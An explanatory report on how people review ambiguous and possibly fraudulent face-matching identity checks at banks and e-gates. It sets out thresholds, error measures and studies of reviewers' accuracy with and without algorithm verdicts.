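# Human review of ambiguous and adversarial identity checks with AI advice

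## How does an identity check work, and when does a person decide?

Identity verification means checking that a person is who they claim to be. Banks do it before opening an account, and border guards do it before letting a traveller through. In many checks, software now compares a live picture of the person's face with one reference picture, usually the portrait in a passport or identity card. When the software cannot settle a case, or flags a possible fake, the case often goes to a reviewer, a person with or without specialist training who decides or confirms the check. The reviewer usually also sees AI advice, which is a general term for output from the software such as a verdict, a score or a warning.

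*Identity Proofing Overview*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides an identity check into three steps. Resolution collects enough documents and details to pick out one person. Validation establishes that they are genuine. Verification ties the document to the person presenting it. Face comparison is part of verification, and even a perfect match doesn't establish who the person is if the document is forged.

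### A bank application

When an applicant opens an account with a European Union bank from her phone, with no employee on the line, the main guidance on what the bank has to check is the European Banking Authority's *Final report and guidelines on the use of remote customer onboarding solutions* (2022).

The customer photographs her identity card, and software reads her name, date of birth and document number from the picture. The bank then has to check the document by comparing the card's layout and lettering with official specimens and looking for altered details or a swapped portrait. It also has to make sure she photographed the card itself, not a picture of it on a screen.

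Next she films her own face. A liveness test checks that a living person is in front of the camera, either by requiring a particular action or by analysing the recording alone. Finally, software compares her face with the portrait on the card.

The European guidelines ask for "strong and reliable algorithms" at this point, without giving figures. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written for US government services, sets numerical limits for each stage. Document-checking software may accept up to one in ten fraudulent documents and reject up to one in ten genuine ones. Fewer than 7 in 100 attempts to fool the camera with a fake may succeed. The face comparison may confuse two different people at most once in 10,000 comparisons, and may fail to recognise the right person at most once in 100. Out of 1,000 honest applicants, software that only just met these limits would stop 100 at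 the document check and about nine more at the face comparison, so most honest people waiting for a reviewer would be there because of their documents.

The application can end in acceptance, rejection or referral. If the face comparison does not reach the confidence the bank requires, the European Banking Authority expects additional controls. Its suggestions for making a check more reliable include a one-time passcode, a telephone call and a first payment from an account in the customer's own name. If the evidence is so poor that it leaves ambiguity, the bank should stop the check and either restart it or send the applicant to a face-to-face one. This seems right, since a reviewer cannot recover detail that the camera did not capture. For people who fail the automated steps, NIST recommends a trusted referee with extra training in exceptions such as missing papers or a recent change of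 name.

### A border crossing

*Best Practice Operational Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems*, from the EU's border agency Frontex, describes much the same sequence for a traveller at an airport e-gate. The traveller puts the passport on a reader, which scans the printed code on the data page. The system uses the code to confirm that the traveller may use the gate, and examines the page's optical security features. It then reads the chip and verifies the digital signature on its contents. A valid signature means that nobody has changed the portrait since the issuing country stored it, but the stored portrait may already have been fraudulent, such as a morph, which is a photograph blended from two or more faces.

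A camera then films the traveller, and software compares the pictures with the chip portrait until one matches or the time runs out, as Frontex's *Best Practice Technical Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems* (2015) describe. The repeated comparisons give an honest traveller who blinks or looks away another chance to match, but they also give an impostor another chance.

If a picture matches and the database queries return no hits, the gate opens. If none matches, the operator, a border guard at a monitoring station, decides. The operator's screen must show the overall result and should also show the two pictures, with further detail on request. Some systems let the operator admit the traveller from the station. Otherwise an officer repeats the check by hand, and a traveller who still raises doubts goes to a "second line" for closer examination. Travellers with a database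 hit or an unreadable chip also go to the second line.

Visitors from outside the EU now face a further comparison under the Entry/Exit System. The system replaces passport stamps for short stays with a digital record that includes a facial image and fingerprints, and it became fully operational on 10 April 2026 (The Brussels Times, *New EU border system replaces passport stamps with biometrics*, 2026). By September, however, officials had informally allowed nine countries to postpone the full biometric checks with no end date (Liang, *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks*, 2026).

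Identity checks at the bank and the border differ most in who controls the equipment. At the border gate, the state owns the camera and lighting, and a guard is watching. The bank receives everything through the applicant's phone and has to work out whether the phone's camera took the pictures.

### Scores, thresholds and the review queue

Face comparison software turns each picture into a set of numbers called a template and computes a similarity score from two templates. Two pictures of the same person tend to score higher than pictures of two different people, but the ranges overlap. Whoever runs the system chooses a threshold, and the software reports a match when a pair scores above it. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that score above the threshold, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that score below it.

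An invented example shows how reducing one of the two errors can increase the other. Suppose an algorithm scores twenty pairs from 0 to 100. The ten same-person pairs score 96, 93, 91, 88, 85, 82, 78, 71, 64 and 52. The ten different-person pairs score 74, 67, 56, 45, 39, 34, 27, 23, 18 and 12.

| Threshold | False matches (out of 10) | False non-matches (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 0 |
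| 60 | 2 | 1 |
| 70 | 1 | 2 |
| 80 | 0 | 4 |

No single threshold gets all twenty pairs right. If the software uses two thresholds, accepting everything above 80 and rejecting everything below 50, it makes no mistakes, but the seven pairs in between (four same-person, three different-person) go into a review queue for a person to check. Narrowing the band to between 60 and 75 cuts the queue to four pairs, but the software then wrongly rejects the same-person pair at 52. Somebody therefore has to choose how long the queue will be, usually with staff costs in mind.

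Real systems work at much lower error rates. In 2015, Frontex called for a false match rate of at most 0.1 per cent and a false non-match rate of at most 5 per cent. Algorithms have improved a great deal since. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on the kind of pictures governments use, current algorithms have a false non-match rate below 1 per cent with fewer than one false match in a million. The Entry/Exit System requires a false non-match rate below 1 per cent for faces at a fixed false match rate, according to Biometric Update's *EU sets biometric standards for entry exit system*.

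Even when error rates are low, most of the travellers referred to a guard are genuine. Suppose 10,000 travellers, ten of them impostors, pass through gates that only just meet the 2015 limits. The gates would turn back about 500 honest travellers and the ten impostors, so roughly one in fifty of the people referred to the guard would be an impostor. Early gates performed worse than the limits. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, cited reports of e-gates that rejected large numbers of genuine travellers and accepted some glaring mismatches, including men as women.

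A published false match rate also doesn't show how well the system detects an impostor who has chosen a passport because its owner resembles him. Frontex recommends measuring the rate on site by comparing each traveller's live picture with the passport portraits of the last ten people through the gate, over at least 30,000 comparisons. This measures how often a random stranger would pass, and an impostor using a lookalike's passport has a better chance than that.

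Different algorithms also score on different scales. To compare four commercial algorithms, Edakoth and colleagues had to run each one on pictures of about 2,100 people and find the score that one in 1,000 pairs of different people exceeds, then one in 10,000, and so on to one in a million. A reviewer who sees a score of 87 learns very little from it without knowing how often that algorithm scores pairs of different people that high. A single threshold also produces different error rates for different demographic groups. NIST allows the error rates for any group to be up to 25 per cent higher than the overall rate, and rules out setting a separate threshold for each group.

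### Verification and identification

All of this concerns one-to-one comparison, which checks whether a person is the one in the document. Identification instead compares one picture with many stored pictures to find out who someone is, or whether they are already on file under another name. The Brussels Times' *EU rolls out biometric border system, detecting identity fraud, security risks* (2026) gives an example from Romania, where biometric checks exposed a traveller using two identities with separate documents. Further inquiries found that different member states had refused this traveller entry three times.

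A search is more likely to produce a false match than a single comparison, because it compares one person with many. With a false match rate of one in 10,000, a single comparison is fairly safe, but a search through 10,000 strangers at the same threshold has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one false match, assuming the comparisons are independent (1 − 0.9999^10,000). A search therefore needs a much higher threshold to be as secure. NIST allows false matches in at most one search in 1,000, and forbids a service to refuse someone enrolment because of a search result until a person has reviewed it. It gives twins as an example of how a search could go wrong.

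The reviewer's task also changes, from judging one pair to checking a list of candidates. Fysh and Bindemann describe passport staff who compare each applicant with the eight most similar faces in a database, and they doubt that results from this task apply to e-gate operators, who judge one pair at a time. Some of the best-known evidence on reviewers comes from searches, so it may not apply to checks at a bank or a border gate.

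### Ambiguous and adversarial inputs

An ambiguous input is an honest case that is hard to decide. A traveller's passport portrait may be nine years and one beard out of date. An applicant may have a twin who already holds an account at the same bank. An adversarial input is one that somebody has made or presented in order to deceive the check, such as a stolen passport in the hands of a man who resembles its owner, or a synthetic face on a video call. The main attacks are these:

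- Morph: a photograph blended from two or more faces, so that several people can pass as its subject.
- Deepfake: an image, video or voice that AI has generated or altered to show a person or event that is not real.
- Presentation attack: a fake shown to the camera.
- Injection attack: a fake fed into the system in place of the camera's picture.
- Altered document: a genuine document with changed details or a replaced portrait.

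Attackers can combine these methods, for example by injecting a deepfake or placing a morphed photo in an otherwise genuine passport. NIST warns that all forms of remote checking, including live video sessions with an employee, are vulnerable to injection in some way. Comparing faces does not prevent injection, and liveness tests only make it harder.

Sending pairs of images with mid-range similarity scores to human reviewers suits ambiguous inputs, because an old photograph or a bad camera can lower a genuine pair's score into that range. A good morph or deepfake scores above the threshold, so no reviewer sees it unless something other than the similarity score flags it. NIST therefore requires services to analyse all submitted pictures and video for signs of forgery, and recommends manual review to catch errors in that analysis. Even then, it may be unclear from the picture whether a case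 is ambiguous or adversarial, since a blurred selfie can come from a cheap phone or from someone who blurred it on purpose.

### Three positions for the reviewer

Some reviewers get advice before they decide. In the kind of video session NIST describes, a trained employee compares the applicant with the document and makes the decision, ideally with the results of an automated document check available.

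Other reviewers confirm or overrule a decision that the system has already made. Edakoth and colleagues regard this as the typical arrangement in face recognition, often with staff who have had no standard training in comparing faces. But the system doesn't always reach a decision. When Fysh and Bindemann imitated e-gate work in the laboratory, they labelled each pair of faces "same", "different" or "unresolved". An unresolved pair gives the reviewer no decision to confirm, so the reviewer has to decide alone.

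In the countries that Frontex surveyed, one e-gate operator supervised about five gates on average. Frontex advised a maximum of seven gates per operator on arrivals and ten on departures. An operator should watch for no more than 30 minutes at a stretch when the flow of travellers is steady. Much of the job is scanning the queue for odd behaviour and answering alerts, and the gate can admit most travellers before the operator has compared any faces.

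The three positions are very different, even though one guard may hold all of them within an hour. An experiment in which volunteers study one pair of faces for as long as they like is much more informative about deciding than about supervising five gates. In all three positions, the person works after the system or alongside its advice. Edakoth and colleagues contrast this sequential work with pooled work, usually called fusion, in which the person and the algorithm judge separately and a fixed rule, such as averaging, combines their answers.

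### Measuring a reviewer's judgement

Percentage correct is a poor measure of a reviewer. Someone who calls every pair "same" will be right 99 per cent of the time if 1 per cent of applicants are impostors, and will catch none of them. Researchers therefore borrow two measures from signal detection theory, the standard account of how people pick out a signal from noise. Count a hit when the reviewer says "same" to a same-person pair, and a false alarm when the reviewer says "same" to a different-person pair. Then:

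d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d', measures how well the reviewer tells same from different, and a d' of 0 means guessing. The criterion, c, measures which way the reviewer leans. Here c is positive when the reviewer leans towards "different" and negative when the reviewer leans towards "same".

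Two reviewers can be equally good at telling honest applicants from impostors but differ in how much evidence they need before saying "same". Suppose one has a hit rate of 84 per cent and a false alarm rate of 16 per cent, which gives a d' of about 2 and a c of 0. The other has a hit rate of 50 per cent and a false alarm rate of 2.3 per cent, which also gives a d' of about 2, but a c of about 1. The second reviewer needs more evidence, and so turns away half of the honest applicants but lets through very few impostors. Training in what to look for might raise d'. A change in instructions, or in the penalty for letting an impostor through, might move c without changing d'. In studies of fakes, a hit often means calling a fake "fake", so a positive c there means reluctance to say "fake".

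AUC, the area under the curve, doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. The curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair scores higher than a randomly chosen different-person pair. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers can also calculate an AUC for people who rate their certainty instead of answering yes or no. Edakoth and colleagues used a seven-point scale, from absolutely certain that the people are different to absolutely certain that they are the same, and treated each step as a possible threshold.

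For the twenty invented pairs above, the same-person pair has the higher score in 94 of the 100 possible pairings, so the algorithm's AUC is 0.94. Inside the review band from 50 to 80, the same count gives 6 out of 12, an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. Real results would rarely be this neat, but any band taken from the overlap between the two ranges will contain many pairs that the algorithm ranks badly, so the score gives a reviewer little help there.

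## How well do people judge the face pairs that algorithms get wrong?

Reviewers see few easy pairs because the software has usually decided those already. Untrained people working without AI advice catch most of the false matches that current algorithms make. But they miss a larger share of them as the algorithm's threshold gets stricter, and they also reject many genuine pairs.

### Why unfamiliar faces are hard to match

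People recognise faces they know in almost any photograph. They do much worse with strangers, though they tend to assume they would do as well. *Face matching in a long task* (2015) reports that observers make errors on 10 to 20 per cent of pairs even with two good photographs taken on the same day, probably because people judge the particular picture more than the person. Lighting, expression and viewpoint all alter how a face looks, and someone who has seen a stranger in only one picture can't know which differences come from the picture. *Solving the Border Control Problem* (2016) adds that a change of camera and the time between the pictures also make matching harder.

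Familiarity with a face seems to make it easier to match. Kramer, Jones and Fitousi (2025), in *Face Familiarity and Similarity*, asked 192 people to judge how alike pairs of celebrity photographs looked. The better people knew a celebrity, the more alike two pictures of that celebrity looked to them. A border guard doesn't know the traveller, so two pictures of the same traveller can easily look like two people.

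Error rates also depend heavily on the test, so a reviewer's error rate means little without a description of the pictures used. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) describes two standard tests. The Glasgow Face Matching Test uses pictures taken in a single session with different cameras, and 300 untrained people got 89.9 per cent of its pairs right. The Kent Face Matching Test pairs a passport-style photograph with a student-card picture, taken on average almost nine months apart. Sixty untrained people got 66 per cent of those pairs right, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

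### Passport officers, examiners and super-recognisers

Years of experience do not seem to help. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, tested 30 officers at their own desks in the Sydney Passport Office. Students posed as applicants and handed over cards that brought up either their own photograph or one of a similar-looking student. The officers wrongly rejected 6 per cent of the valid photographs and accepted 14 per cent of the false ones. The test was easy in some ways, because the photographs were only a few days old and the experimenter had to pick each "impostor" from 17 students of the same sex, while a real impostor can look for a much closer match.

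Two years later, White and colleagues compared 27 officers with 38 students on pairs of photographs, some of them from current identity documents. Participants got 70.9 per cent of same-person pairs and 89.4 per cent of different-person pairs right. The officers took much longer than the students but were not significantly more accurate overall. On the short version of the Glasgow test, officers scored 79.2 per cent and the general public 81.3 per cent.

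Nearly all the officers had taken a short course in comparing faces part by part, and they averaged more than eight years in the job. Length of service did not predict accuracy on any of the three tests. White and colleagues point out that officers rarely find out whether a decision was right, so they have little chance to learn.

In White, Dunn and colleagues' *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), untrained people made mistakes on more than half of the candidate lists that commercial software of the time produced from real passport photographs. Passport officers who checked about 60 such lists a day did no better.

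Facial examiners, who specialise in comparing faces feature by feature, are much more accurate. In 2018 NIST published what it called the first measurement of professional examiners in conditions like those of real casework. Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) reports that the average error rate in that test was more than 30 per cent for students and less than 10 per cent for the professional groups. Nine of the 87 professionals reached the maximum score. Noyes (2025), in *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage*, found that 61 examiners and 39 professional teams also outperformed controls on pairs in which one face was masked. But many reviewers lack that training or the time for a full comparison, as Edakoth and colleagues note, so examiners' scores are a poor guide to reviewers' accuracy in a border queue.

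Super-recognisers are people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. *Super-recognizers sample visual information of superior computational value for facial recognition* (2025) describes face recognition as a trait with a strong genetic basis, stable over time and resistant to training. If that is right, an organisation would gain more by choosing reviewers carefully than by training them. Ability varies widely. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024) puts the average observer's error rate at 10 to 30 per cent, with some people consistently near perfect and others barely above chance. White and colleagues found a similar spread among their officers, some of whom scored 100 per cent while a significant proportion scored below 70.

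Trained people vary as well. In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed earlier results from 73 people, including students and examiners, who had each judged 84 face pairs. Some did better than a face algorithm with an AUC of 0.947, while others had AUCs more than 0.09 lower than the algorithm's.

However, laboratory tests are only a rough way to choose people. Ramon and Vowels (2026), in *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, invited all of the Berlin police force's roughly 18,000 officers to take part, and 270 completed three laboratory tests and five tests built from real police material. The 68 who met the laboratory standard for super-recognisers did better as a group on all five police tests. But the laboratory tests were much worse at predicting which individual officers would excel. The police tests involved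 searching for a face among several, so the result may not apply exactly to one-to-one checks.

### False matches from four commercial algorithms

People chose the difficult pairs in many of these tests. Edakoth and colleagues let current commercial algorithms choose them instead. For each of four algorithms they collected false matches and sorted them into three bands:

- Lower: the pair passes at a false match rate of one in 1,000 but not at one in 10,000.
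- Medium: it passes at one in 10,000 but not at one in 100,000.
- Higher: it passes at one in 100,000 but not at one in a million.

After removing twins, the researchers almost always took the highest-scoring pairs left in each band, so the results show people performing close to their worst. They also added the same-person pairs with the lowest scores that still passed at the strictest setting.

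The reviewers were 801 volunteers with no training in face comparison. Each judged twelve pairs from one algorithm: three different-person pairs from each band and three same-person pairs. The pairs appeared in random order, with no time limit. The volunteers saw no score or verdict, since a verdict can sway a reviewer's judgement. The researchers counted "I am not sure" as "different".

| Pairs | Answered "same" | d' | c |
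|---|---|---|---|
| Same person | 67% | – | – |
| Different people, lower band | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| Different people, medium band | about 10% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| Different people, higher band | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

The d' and c values follow from the percentages. The hit rate is 0.67, and z(0.67) is about 0.44. For the false alarm rates, z(0.085) is about −1.37 and z(0.21) about −0.81. So:

Lower band: d' = 0.44 − (−1.37) = 1.81, and c = −[0.44 + (−1.37)] / 2 = 0.465

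Higher band: d' = 0.44 − (−0.81) = 1.25, and c = −[0.44 + (−0.81)] / 2 = 0.185

These values match the published ones apart from rounding. Edakoth and colleagues read the fall in c as a weaker tendency to answer "different" in the higher band. A simpler reading is that the closer lookalikes looked more like one person, which raised the false alarm rate. Because all three bands share one hit rate, any rise in the false alarm rate lowers c by half as much as it lowers d'. The volunteers didn't know which band a pair came from, so they had no reason to treat the bands differently.

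Reviewers therefore caught 91.5 per cent of the false matches in the lower band and 79 per cent in the higher one. Wrong acceptances more than doubled between the bands, though the paper's discussion mistakenly describes detection as falling by more than half. Catching 79 per cent is quite good for untrained people judging pairs that a commercial algorithm had wrongly matched at a strict setting.

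The bigger problem is that reviewers recognised only 67 per cent of the same-person pairs, all of which the algorithms had matched correctly. Suppose reviewers had to confirm 1,000 equally difficult matches, ten of them false matches from the higher band. They would catch about eight of the ten and wrongly reject about 327 of the 990 genuine people. Ordinary genuine pairs would be easier, so reviewers should do better on a real queue. Still, a reviewer who can overrule every match can harm many honest people while catching a few impostors.

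### Fewer errors, closer lookalikes

At a lenient threshold, an algorithm matches some strangers who look only moderately alike, and whom a person can often tell apart. Raising the threshold removes those pairs first. The remaining false matches are between people who look very much alike, at least by the algorithm's measure, so a reviewer has less to go on. Edakoth and colleagues compare their results with an updated version of the Glasgow test, for which people helped pick the difficult pairs. People scored a d' of between 1.64 and 1.75 on that test and 1.24 on the algorithms' higher-band errors, so those errors were harder for people to judge than the test's pairs.

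Edakoth and colleagues warn that strict settings may therefore increase the risk in workflows that rely on human review. But a stricter setting also sends far fewer false matches to the reviewer. The table applies the study's error rates to a million comparisons between random pairs of different people, with a person checking every match. It leaves out the one pair in a million that scores above the higher band, since the study didn't test such pairs.

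| False match rate | False matches for review | Wrongly accepted by the reviewer | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | about 88 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | about 11 | 11% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | about 2 | 21% |

At the strictest setting, the reviewer misses a larger share of the false matches, but far fewer impostors get through in total. The review also becomes less useful, stopping only about seven false matches, compared with about 900 at the most lenient setting. The reviewer still has to look at nearly all the genuine matches and may wrongly reject some of them.

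### Does it matter which algorithm made the error?

The four algorithms were about equally accurate, each with a false non-match rate of 1 per cent or less at every setting, but reviewers found some algorithms' errors harder to catch than others'. In the higher band, reviewers' d' was 1.44 for algorithm D, 1.31 for A, 1.19 for B and 1.06 for C. The d' and c values imply that reviewers wrongly accepted about 17 per cent of the false matches from A and D, 24 per cent from B and 29 per cent from C. In the medium band, there was no significant difference between the algorithms.

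Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers should consider both how many errors an algorithm makes and how well people catch them. The idea is sensible, but the evidence for ranking these four products is weak. About 200 people judged each algorithm's pairs, but only three of those pairs came from the higher band, so one unusually close pair of lookalikes could make an algorithm seem hard to supervise. A buyer would need to repeat the test with many more pairs.

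The study has other limits. Each volunteer saw nine different-person pairs and only three same-person pairs, which may have encouraged people to answer "different" and so made them look better at catching false matches and worse at recognising genuine pairs. Border guards, who see mostly honest travellers, could develop the opposite habit. The pictures were also unusually clean, with frontal faces, neutral expressions and even lighting. Twelve pairs per person is too few to show the effects of fatigue or practice.

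### What happens when the picture is poor?

Merino and colleagues measured how low resolution affects people's judgement. They showed 100 untrained people 320 pairs of police mugshots, half of them same-person pairs. They kept one picture in each pair sharp and reduced the other to 30, 20, 15, 10 or 5 pixels between the pupils, compared with about 100 in the originals. Participants could answer "no", "probably not", "unsure", "probably yes" or "yes". The table gives their average certainty, counting a definite answer as 100 per cent, a "probably" as 50 and "unsure" as 0. The last column shows results for ArcFace, an openly available face recognition method, on the same pictures.

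| Pixels between pupils | People's accuracy | People's certainty | ArcFace's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

When pictures shrank from 30 to 10 pixels, people's accuracy fell by more than 15 percentage points, but their certainty fell by only about two points. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether a picture is too small to judge.

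The 35.9 per cent at 5 pixels is below chance partly because "unsure" could never count as correct. A certainty of 70.7 per cent means that at least 70.7 per cent of the answers leaned towards a decision, so at most about 51 per cent of those answers were right (35.9 divided by 70.7), which is no better than chance. Merino and colleagues conclude that people beat the algorithm at this resolution, but neither result would be useful in an identity check.

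At every resolution, people judged different-person pairs more accurately than same-person pairs, and the gap was widest in the poorest pictures. At 5 pixels they got 42.7 per cent of different-person pairs right and 29 per cent of same-person pairs. A reviewer with a blurred picture is therefore, again, more likely to reject an honest person than to accept an impostor. Asking for another picture is usually better than judging a blurred one. If the algorithm can still tell faces apart at 10 pixels while people are guessing, passing the case to an untrained reviewer makes the decision less reliable.

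### Do people and algorithms fail on the same pairs?

Review helps most when people can easily spot the algorithm's errors, and there are reasons to expect that they at least sometimes can. Edakoth and colleagues note that a person can use marks, scars or tattoos that an algorithm may ignore. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, distinguish false non-matches from false matches. A false non-match often comes from something a person can see and allow for, such as a mask, an injury or make-up. A false match at a strict setting is usually between two people with similar features, so the reviewer has much less visible evidence of the error.

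Knoche and Rigoll (2023), in *Tackling Face Verification Edge Cases*, gave 60 people pairs from public test sets with large age gaps, turned heads, masks or poor image quality. People made more mistakes on pairs where three face recognition models of the time were less certain, but they were more accurate than the models on pairs where the models' certainty was below 10 per cent. Results were worse for lookalikes in an earlier study reported in *Reliable Detection of Doppelgängers based on Deep Face Representations* (2022), where people and early algorithms both came close to guessing.

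Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025), in *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition*, looked most directly at the overlap between human and machine errors. They collected all 363 pairs that two older, openly available models had got wrong between them, and added 180 that both had got right. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers averaged their answers. People were wrong on only 4.8 per cent of the 126 false matches, or about six pairs. They did much worse on same-person pairs, calling about 30 per cent of them different, and tended to make these mistakes on pairs the models had also missed. People made more errors when both models had failed than when only one had.

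The 4.8 per cent is well below the 8.5 to 21 per cent that Edakoth and colleagues found. Averaging three people's judgements removes some individual mistakes, and older models' false matches may also be less convincing than those of commercial products at strict settings. Contrary to what Barragan and colleagues expected, people were worse at correcting false non-matches, the errors on same-person pairs, than false matches. A tendency to answer "different" would explain both findings, because it helps people reject false matches but makes them poor at recognising genuine applicants whom the software has rejected.

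More recent work suggests that the best reviewers may judge faces much as algorithms do. Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues (2026) compared the judgements of 4,000 people with those of commercial and open-source algorithms in *The influence of face recognition ability and race*. According to the Lucy Family Institute's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* (2026), people and algorithms generally agreed on how similar faces looked, and people who were better at recognising faces agreed with the algorithms at least 15 per cent more often. This doesn't prove that they make the same mistakes, because two good judges will often agree simply because both are right. Still, it means an organisation can't assume that a talented reviewer will catch what the algorithm missed.

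How much the overlap matters follows from a simple rule:

P(both wrong) = P(algorithm wrong) × P(reviewer wrong, given that the algorithm is wrong)

The reviewer's general error rate is correct for the last term only if the reviewer and the algorithm fail independently. At a false match rate of one in 100,000, a million random impostor comparisons produce ten false matches. A bank that had tested its reviewers on lower-band pairs, where they wrongly accept 8.5 per cent, would expect them to let through fewer than one of the ten. At the higher-band rate of 21 per cent, they would let through about two. If the reviewers accepted every pair that the algorithm wrongly matched, all ten would get through, however well the reviewers had scored on ordinary faces. To find out how many false matches its reviewers catch, the bank would have to test them on false matches from its own algorithm, at the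 threshold it uses.

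## What happens when the reviewer sees the algorithm's verdict?

In the study by Edakoth and colleagues, the volunteers who judged commercial algorithms' false matches saw only the faces. Most reviewers also see the software's verdict and tend to agree with it, whether it is right or wrong. If the software is usually right, seeing its verdict makes them more accurate. But in experiments from 2022 to 2025, people who had advice from a highly accurate algorithm still made more mistakes on average than the algorithm alone, partly because they followed wrong advice (overreliance) but more because they rejected correct advice (underreliance).

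### Can people ignore a verdict?

In 2018, Fysh and Bindemann simulated e-gate work using made-up verdicts. Three groups of 30 students each judged 210 pairs of photographs, each made up of a plain portrait and a student-card photograph. As at a border, most pairs were genuine, and only 15 showed two different people. A coloured label beside each pair gave the right answer for 60 per cent of pairs, the wrong answer for 20 per cent, and "unresolved" for the rest.

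The researchers warned the first two groups that some labels were wrong. They told one group to ignore the labels and the other to check each pair carefully before answering. The table shows the percentage of pairs each group got right.

| Instruction | Pairs | Right label | Unresolved | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | Same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels | Different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
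| Check each pair | Same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check each pair | Different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

Students who were trying to ignore the labels still did eight or nine percentage points worse with a wrong label than with a right one. For students who were checking the labels, as an employer would naturally tell reviewers to do, the gap was about 20 points. Their accuracy at spotting two different people, which is how a reviewer catches an impostor, was 69 per cent with no label, 70 per cent with a right one and 48 per cent with a wrong one.

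In the third group, the researchers tried to build trust. They removed all the wrong labels from the first 140 pairs and told the students after each of the first 70 whether their answer was right. When wrong labels appeared in the last 70 pairs, accuracy was 25 points lower with a wrong label than with a right one for same-person pairs, and 39 points lower for different-person pairs. The 39-point figure is uncertain because each student saw only one wrongly labelled different-person pair in that block, for a total of 30 answers. Wrong labels did significantly more harm in this group than in the group that was ignoring them, but not significantly more than in the group that was checking.

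### The same faces with opposite verdicts

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, separated the effect of the verdict from that of the faces. They gave 376 volunteers in Maryland a paper questionnaire with twelve difficult pairs of faces, and left out 33 people who had misjudged pairs of celebrities. The volunteers rated their certainty about each pair on a seven-point scale. One group saw no verdict. The others saw "same person" or "different people" beside each pair, and half of them saw the opposite verdict from the other half. The verdicts were therefore right half the time, and any difference between the two halves' answers to a pair came from the verdict.

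| Label | "Same" to same-person pairs | "Same" to different-person pairs | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The label had no clear effect on sensitivity, d', but it moved the criterion, c. Volunteers who saw a "same person" label said "same" more often, whether or not the faces matched. Ratings shifted by only 0.39 of a step on average, but by a full step near the middle of the scale, enough to turn "not sure" into "somewhat certain" that the faces belonged to one person. Overall accuracy stayed between 73 and 75 per cent with or without labels, because the right labels helped about as much as the wrong ones hurt, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the labels' effect.

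Howard and colleagues also told some volunteers that a computer had made the decisions, and others that a person had. Eighteen per cent distrusted identifications by other people and only 8 per cent distrusted those by computers, but the labels had almost the same effect whichever source volunteers were given. Barragan and colleagues later found the same bias towards the label, and it was stronger when the faces were masked.

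### How much does accurate advice help?

Labels that are wrong on a fifth or a half of all pairs can show that a verdict influences reviewers, but no border agency would buy a system that inaccurate. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, used much more accurate advice, based on a real face algorithm's verdicts on a test of 168 pairs. The algorithm made no mistakes, so they reversed its verdict on a few pairs, which in most of the experiments were those closest to its threshold. Across five experiments, groups of about 40 to 50 people in the UK judged half the pairs alone and the other half with the verdict in view. Control groups who judged both halves without advice did not improve.

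Two later studies used simulated systems of the same kind. The 160 Americans in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* judged 40 pairs alone and then 40 with advice. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 Americans for a first answer to each pair, showed them the verdict, and then asked for a final answer. The researchers told every group in the table how accurate the system was.

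| Study | Algorithm alone | People alone | People with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carragher and Hancock, first experiment | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Carragher and Hancock, less accurate system | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Carragher and Hancock, errors on easy pairs | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Carragher and Hancock, errors on hard pairs | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |
| *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* | 95.0% | 82.2% | 91.3% |
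| Hua and colleagues | 92.3% | 65.3% | 78.9% |

Advice improved accuracy by 7 to 14 percentage points, a large gain for a task in which experience hardly helps. But a reviewer is meant to improve the whole check. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* defines a collaborative accuracy gain as a person and an algorithm together doing better than either does alone. A person achieves this by correcting the algorithm's errors and deferring to it when their own judgment is wrong. None of these groups achieved this gain on average. In Carragher and Hancock's experiments, adding a similarity score to the verdict or not telling people how accurate the system was made no significant difference.

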